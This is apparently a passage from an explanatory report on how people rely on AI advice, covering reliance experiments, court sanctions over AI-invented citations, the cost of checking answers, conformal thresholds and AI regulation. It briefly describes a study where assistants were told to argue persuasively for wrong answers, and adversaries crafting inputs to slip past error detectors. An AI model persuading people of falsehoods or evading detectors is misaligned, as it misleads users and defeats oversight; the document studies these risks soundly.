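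The assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer than for a wrong one, but only when the participant was already very confident. In a comparison with human advisers, participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time.

The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. An assistant told to defend falsehoods is also a harsher test than one that makes ordinary mistakes. But the result about feedback matters for any decision whose outcome becomes known late or never. A buyer who picks supplier A seldom finds out how supplier B's pumps would have performed, so years of using an assistant may teach the buyer little about when to distrust it.

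### Right answers that people don't use

People may rely too much on AI, but they may also fail to benefit from its good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 US physicians, some of whom could use a language model while the others had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources (confidence interval 2 to 30 points). The size of that advantage is uncertain, and part of it may come from better prompts.

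Members of the public can also fail to benefit from a capable model. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in most cases, but the people using them usually did not, and these people did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't take up a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or read the reply more carefully. Chatbots have also improved since the study.

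In Bo and colleagues' experiment, described below, participants who got ordinary AI advice on logic questions rejected about a third of the correct advice and accepted more than half of the incorrect advice. The problem was therefore more that they trusted wrong answers than that they trusted the AI too much overall, so a general warning to trust AI less would address only part of it.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

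Designers have tried to help people tell right answers from wrong ones by showing more than the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers and a reply from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table use the formula for final accuracy to calculate how often people would answer correctly if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time and they behaved the same way.

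| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Overall, AI right 50% | Overall, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy but lowered the share of the AI's errors that people caught, because they made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Links helped whether the answer was right or wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, showing explanations and links together gives the highest accuracy, but people would catch fewer of its errors than with links alone. A hospital that worries about rare, serious errors might reasonably prefer links alone.

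Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open any of the links. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so even people who opened one answered incorrectly nearly two-thirds of the time.

Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions therefore helped people avoid the wrong answer, but most people missed or ignored them. Only three questions had contradictory explanations,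 and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

Kim and colleagues also chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the low accuracy in the table doesn't show how well people do on ordinary questions.

### Doubt and delay

Other aids try to make people stop and think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people decide for themselves before they saw an AI's suggestion, or making them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

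Bo and colleagues had all 400 of their participants answer first, then showed them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. One group saw the ordinary advice. The others saw it with one of three changes:

- A disclaimer reminded them to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The advice led towards an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the last step.

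The table shows results for cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer to a logic question from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Ignored wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

With ordinary advice, people who had already committed to their own answer ignored only 44% of the wrong advice, so deciding first is not enough by itself. Highlighting raised this share to 62%, but people also followed less of the right advice (a drop that could be due to chance). If the measured effects are accurate, highlighting increases the overall share of correct choices only when less than about 56% of the advice is right, because with a better AI people would reject more right answers than they would avoid errors.

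Surprisingly, the disclaimer, a single fixed sentence, was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The evidence is weak, though, because this was one of many comparisons and only just reached significance (p = 0.04). In a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, none of the changes improved this balance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears every time.

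In the bean task, leaving the answer implicit reduced the share of useful advice that people took into account from 91% to 67%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the question. Many apparently didn't think the last calculation was worth the effort.

A warning that varies with the answer should be harder to ignore than a fixed one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating colour-coded red, yellow or green. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points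 higher than those without (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light may also work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three other models had no particular reason to make them too. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make the same one, so the light could be green even though the answer is wrong.

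### When somebody else was supposed to check

An organisation can act on an AI's error even when several people see the answer first, though each extra reader should make the error more likely to be caught. This happened in Illinois, where a court in December 2025 fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over false citations in filings for the Chicago Housing Authority. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes how the citations got through.

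The lawyer who drafted the text, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent cases. She also said she knew that other partners, including the lead counsel, would review her work. They did, but the lead counsel told the court that he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review.

Ignorance of the risk does not explain the mistake well, because several of the firm's lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles about the dangers of using AI without verification. The firm's policy also required anyone who used AI in a brief to review its output "meticulously", but the person who had used it expected the partners to catch what she missed.

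The opposing lawyers checked the citations and first reported one case that did not exist. The lead counsel argued that this was only one of the 58 cases cited, but the opposing lawyers then found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the claim, and further hallucinations in two earlier filings. The judge was most critical of how the lawyers who had cited the cases behaved after the first error was reported, when they had time to find and disclose all the errors.

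Opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a lawyer's brief to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited two nonexistent cases and contained a false quotation. According to Mondaq, he denied using AI and later said he had copied the passage from another brief, which nobody could locate. He could have caught the error by looking up the cases, but he apparently trusted the earlier brief. The opposing lawyers missed it too, and the court wrote that their failure "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

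The opponents' oversight is understandable because the false citations supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, so they had nothing to gain by challenging it. People tend to check claims they want to defeat. In a New York bankruptcy case that April, the opposing lawyers did notice hallucinated citations in an emergency motion and told the other side, which then reported its own errors to the court.

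An advisory report to a public body may have no opposing side to challenge it. In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match against Aston Villa, and the group barred them. The police material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable at first attributed the error to a Google search, but in January 2026 he told MPs that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

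The officer who used Copilot, the senior officers responsible for the advice and the members of the safety group could all have found the error by checking a list of past fixtures. But the group relied on the police for intelligence about the visiting fans, and may have seen no reason to verify a football result. A review by the police inspectorate found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the ban it already preferred. Its officers therefore had the least reason to check a match that seemed to support their case.

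## How much checking does a decision need?

How much checking a decision needs depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, how much time and money another check would take, and how many errors it would catch. Suppose a purchasing department asks an AI assistant 1,000 questions about suppliers, and 50 of the answers are wrong. The department runs a detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

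| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Most of the flagged answers are right, although the detector is fairly good, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. If a share e of all answers is wrong, and the detector flags a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones, the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is

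e · h / (e · h + (1 − e) · f).

As errors become rarer, a flagged answer is less likely to be wrong, which the AUROC doesn't show. If the assistant improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same detector flags 107 of 1,000 answers, of which 8 (7.5%) are wrong. Of the 893 answers it doesn't flag, two (0.2%) are wrong.

### When a further check pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. A further check costs k and catches a share c of the errors. Without the check, the expected loss is p · L. With it, the department pays k and still expects to lose p · (1 − c) · L. The check therefore pays when

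p · c · L > k.

Say that a wrong answer costs £50,000, and that for £100 an employee can go back to the original documents and catch 90% of errors. For an answer that the detector did not flag, the expected saving is

10/865 · 0.9 · £50,000 ≈ £520,

or £420 after paying for the check. For a flagged answer it is about £13,300. So even the answers that the detector passed deserve checking.

At these stakes the department should check every answer, so the detector doesn't help it decide what to check. The detector helps only when the loss from an error is between about £375 and £9,600, where only flagged answers are worth a £100 check. Below that range no answer is worth checking, and above it every answer is. The table gives the total expected cost for the 1,000 answers, which is the price of the checks plus the losses from uncaught errors.

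| Policy | Loss of £5,000 per error | Loss of £50,000 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £250,000 | £2,500,000 |
| Check flagged answers | £83,500 | £713,500 |
| Check everything | £125,000 | £350,000 |

The 90% catch rate has to hold for the errors that the detector missed, which may be harder to find than average. If the further check is a second language model, it may make the same mistakes as the first. An employee who sees no flag may also read less carefully. In the example, an unflagged answer is not worth checking if the catch rate for these errors is below about 17%.

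### What the rule leaves out

The rule relies on averages, so it suits a company that makes thousands of similar purchases but not one that a single loss would bankrupt. A hospital can't offset a death with the money it saved on other checks. When harm can't be undone, it makes more sense to decide first how small the chance of error must be, then find the cheapest way to achieve that. In the example, an unflagged answer that passes the employee's check still has about a 1 in 865 chance of being wrong, which may be acceptable for a pump but not for a drug dose.

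The department can also reduce the loss from an error instead of the chance of one. It can order ten pumps on trial before it orders 500, so that it loses only ten if the answer is wrong.

The cost of a check, k, should include any delay it causes. If the factory loses £2,000 for every day without a pump and the check takes a day, k is £2,100. The check then saves more than it costs only if the answer was flagged. The rule as written doesn't account for the possibility that a check rejects a right answer.

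The rule also doesn't account for the fact that one person may save time by not checking while another bears the loss. Feldman saved time by not reading his cases, and Affable lost its lawsuit. The rule gives a sensible result only if L includes what other people stand to lose.

Finally, the department has to know its error rates, and it can learn them only by checking. If it never checks unflagged answers, it won't find out that ten of the 865 are wrong. A random sample of 100 of these would contain no errors about 30% of the time. The department would need roughly 260 checks without an error to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1.2%. A random check is thus worth more than the rule implies, because its result also helps the department with later answers.

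### Setting a threshold on past cases

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the detector raises a flag. Conformal methods set this threshold using past cases with known answers, so that the error rate stays under a chosen cap. They don't require assumptions about how the model works.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the idea to answers from GPT-4. The software splits an answer into claims, scores each claim for reliability and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, it first finds, for each past answer, the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If there are 99 past answers, it sorts their thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th.

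If the new answer is like the old ones, its required threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in this order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, so everything left in the new answer is true at least 90% of the time. For n past answers and a permitted error rate α, the software uses the threshold at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With this method, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. But an answer also counts as correct if the method removes all its claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict targets often left answers empty or useless.

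Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For the purchasing department, the loss could be 1 when a wrong answer gets through without a flag and 0 otherwise. If R is the average loss on n past cases, the method takes the mildest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

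The term 1/(n + 1) comes from counting the new case as an error. With ten missed errors in 1,000 cases, the left side is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. The detector's current threshold therefore supports a cap of 1.1% but not 1%. To meet a 1% cap, the department would have to tighten the threshold until the detector missed at most nine errors.

This caps the share of all answers that are both wrong and unflagged. A buyer with an unflagged answer would rather know what share of the unflagged answers are wrong. That share is harder to cap because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the detector flags another 100 answers and all of them are right, the share rises from 10/865 (1.2%) to 10/765 (1.3%).

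*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an earlier method for capping this rate misses its target. The earlier method picks the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable on past cases, but a threshold can look acceptable by luck. The paper's own method starts from a threshold that separate data has shown to be safe, then relaxes it by a limited number of cases. The drawback is that when the starting threshold has little margin, the method can relax it only slightly or not at all.

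Even a perfect detector has to hold back some answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum when a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target among accepted answers is α:

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 5% of answers are wrong and the target is 1%, the minimum share to withhold is 0.04/0.99, so the department must withhold at least 41 of the 1,000 answers. Its detector withholds 135, of which 95 were right, and still misses the target. In one of Kotte's own tests, a model made errors on 24% of a task that involved finding names in text. To meet a target of 10%, any method would have to withhold at least 15.6% of the model's answers.

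The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that the overall rate can stay under the cap while hard questions have a far larger share of the errors than of the answers. Suppose 100 of the department's 865 unflagged answers concern new suppliers and contain eight of the ten missed errors. The error rate is then 8% for new suppliers and 0.3% for the rest. A £100 check saves about £3,600 on an answer about a new supplier and only about £118 on any other, so the department should focus its checking on new suppliers.

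### When new cases stop resembling old ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble past ones. More precisely, they assume exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable.

This assumption fails when facts change. Suppose the department set its threshold in March, and 5% of the unflagged answers that were correct then are out of date by June. The assistant repeats them as consistently as before, so a detector that relies on consistency gives them the same scores. The error rate among unflagged answers rises from 1.2% to about 6%, and no one can tell from the detector's output.

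*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage (how often the guarantee holds) is limited by how much the past cases differ from the new one. If older cases differ more, the department can reduce the loss by giving them less weight. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that this makes the result less stable, because fewer cases effectively count. If each case gets 1% less weight than the one after it, 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones. Weighting also helps only with gradual change, so it can't adjust the threshold for a price rise that happened this morning.

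A new kind of question can have the same effect as a changed fact. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in settings where the models made more errors than the target allowed. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

The threshold can fail even if neither the questions nor the facts change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested a version of the method that returns a set of possible answers, meant to have a 90% chance of including the right one. The tests used eight small models and changed only temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In one comparison, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to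 choose the threshold. With other settings the average was 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. In other comparisons the damage was slight, so a company has to test the threshold again to find out how much a change of settings matters.

An adversary is worse than any of these changes, because someone is choosing the new cases to get past the threshold. In Hu and Su's *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw other agents unanimously give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with false ones that a model might plausibly have produced, and reliability fell further below the target as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the past cases restored reliability but left more answers empty. A defender would also have to guess how many falsehoods to expect.

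In the department's case, a dishonest supplier might find a kind of document whose false claims the detector never flags. The chance that an unflagged answer about that supplier is wrong could then be close to 100% instead of 1.2%, and a £100 check would save up to £45,000. The past error rate does not measure this risk, so the department needs some reason besides the score to check such a supplier, for example that the contract is large or that all the evidence comes from the supplier.

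### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

The chance of error is itself an estimate, and the evidence for it may be strong or weak. US intelligence agencies require their analysts to distinguish how likely something is from how well supported that estimate is. *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives each term for likelihood a numerical range, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain". Confidence is a separate judgement about the quality of the sources and reasoning, and analysts may not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. When AI researchers refer to a model's confidence, they usually mean something closer to the directive's term "likelihood".

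A short paper from the National Intelligence University describes likelihood and confidence as separate but not separable. In its invented examples, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and that confidence in this judgement is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

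Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a supplier will deliver on time at 70%. It may have found that 7 of 10 earlier deliveries were on time, or 700 of 1,000. If the next three deliveries are late, the on-time rate falls to 7/13, or 54%, in the first case but stays at about 70% in the second. The 70% figure alone doesn't show this difference, which affects how useful more checking would be. A call to two of the supplier's other customers could change the decision if only ten deliveries are on record, but probably not if there are 1,000.

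ICD 203 gives no numerical scale for confidence, so one analyst's "moderate" may be another's "low". It does define likelihood words by ranges, but the definitions don't show whether analysts use the words accurately. To check, someone has to record the judgements and later count how many of the "likely" events happened.

The US intelligence community's analytic standards date from 2007, and the director last approved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. A companion directive, ICD 206, covers how analysts must source their reports. Federal News Network reports that a newer standard covers how to cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

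### Records for reopening a decision

A purchasing department can avoid Feldman's position, unable to explain how an error arose, by keeping a record when it makes a decision.

| What to keep | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A copy of each document, as well as the link | To see what the AI read, even if the page has changed since |
| Dates | When the price list took effect, when the software fetched it, when the buyer decided | To tell whether the information was current |
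| Model version and settings | The exact model, its temperature, the detector's threshold | To find decisions that a faulty version affected |
| Context | The question, instructions, retrieved passages, tool results and saved memories | To look for planted text, or a preference that the buyer had revealed |
| Checks | Who checked which claim, against what, and with what result | To see what nobody checked |

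*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls such a record "decision–action lineage". An auditor can follow it from the source data through retrieval, recommendation, decision and action to the effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. The record needs to include actions and their effects because an agent's action often creates new data. If an agent orders from supplier A, the order appears in the company's files, and another agent may later read it as a sign that the company trusts A.

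In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also want technical systems that track provenance, meaning where information came from and what happened to it. They treat falsifiability as a condition of trusting an AI agent. A provenance record helps because a critic can test a specific source or step instead of arguing with the conclusion.

Suppose the body that issues safety certificates announces in June that supplier A's certificate was forged. If the department recorded what each decision relied on, it can search for every decision that used the certificate, rather than depend on employees to remember what an assistant told them in March. The department can also write down in advance what would make it review a decision, such as A's price rising by more than 5% or its certificate expiring.

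The same arithmetic applies to reopening a decision, which is worthwhile when the chance that a review will change the decision, multiplied by the money the change would still save, exceeds the cost of the review. A forged certificate is a strong reason to review a contract that the company can still cancel. If the pumps are already in use, the company can't undo the original decision, but it may still need to replace them.

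A record also lets people judge a decision by what the buyer could have known at the time. The buyer was unlucky if the forged certificate passed a check with the issuing body in March, but careless if nobody made that check, even if the pumps happen to work.

A record of the context shows what the model read but not which part of it produced the answer. Running the same question again may give a different answer, or may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model. Records may also contain trade secrets or personal data, so the company has to restrict access to them. It also has to prevent anyone from quietly rewriting them after a bad decision, which is a matter of data integrity in the ordinary security sense.

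### What rules require

Current rules on AI errors mostly set out duties without limiting the number of errors. NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary generative AI profile in July 2024 that uses the term "confabulation" for false content a system states confidently. The profile suggests many measures for organisations, including verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so one company could follow it and accept ten times as many wrong answers as another.

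OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, includes misinformation in the 2025 edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers hallucination and overreliance, and its recommendations include human oversight and checking outputs against trusted sources. It gives developers a reason to take responsibility for false answers even when no attacker caused them. But the recommendations don't include measuring how many errors human reviewers catch, and in experiments people often miss them.

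The EU's AI Act is binding, but the relevant articles cover only systems that it classes as high-risk:

- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions along with the measures used. It also requires protection against attacks such as data poisoning.

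A buyer can't tell from an accuracy figure for the system alone how accurate the system and its human overseer are together. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These duties are also not yet in force. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that screens CVs falls into the first group, but an assistant that compares pumps would presumably fall into neither, even if the contract were large.

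Courts already enforce a much stricter duty on lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that this includes reading the cited cases and confirming that they exist. Failla applied that decision to Feldman. According to the National Law Review, she objected to his repeated filing of citations that he refused to verify, but not to the use of AI for research and writing.

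Under this duty, a lawyer can't use the cost rule to skip a citation, even if the detector passed it or the expected loss is less than the price of a check. This is reasonable because much of the loss falls on the client, the opponent and the court. The fee award made Feldman bear some of that loss. The opposing lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, and Failla accepted his rate of $575 an hour and most of his time. She then cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. The award therefore doesn't measure all the harm he caused, and it leaves out what Affable lost.

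A lawyer can also meet the duty to read a case without understanding it well. But under Failla's ruling, not knowing that citations are false isn't always an excuse. She did not need to find that Feldman knew his were false, because he was aware of a high probability that his way of using AI would produce false citations and filed them anyway.
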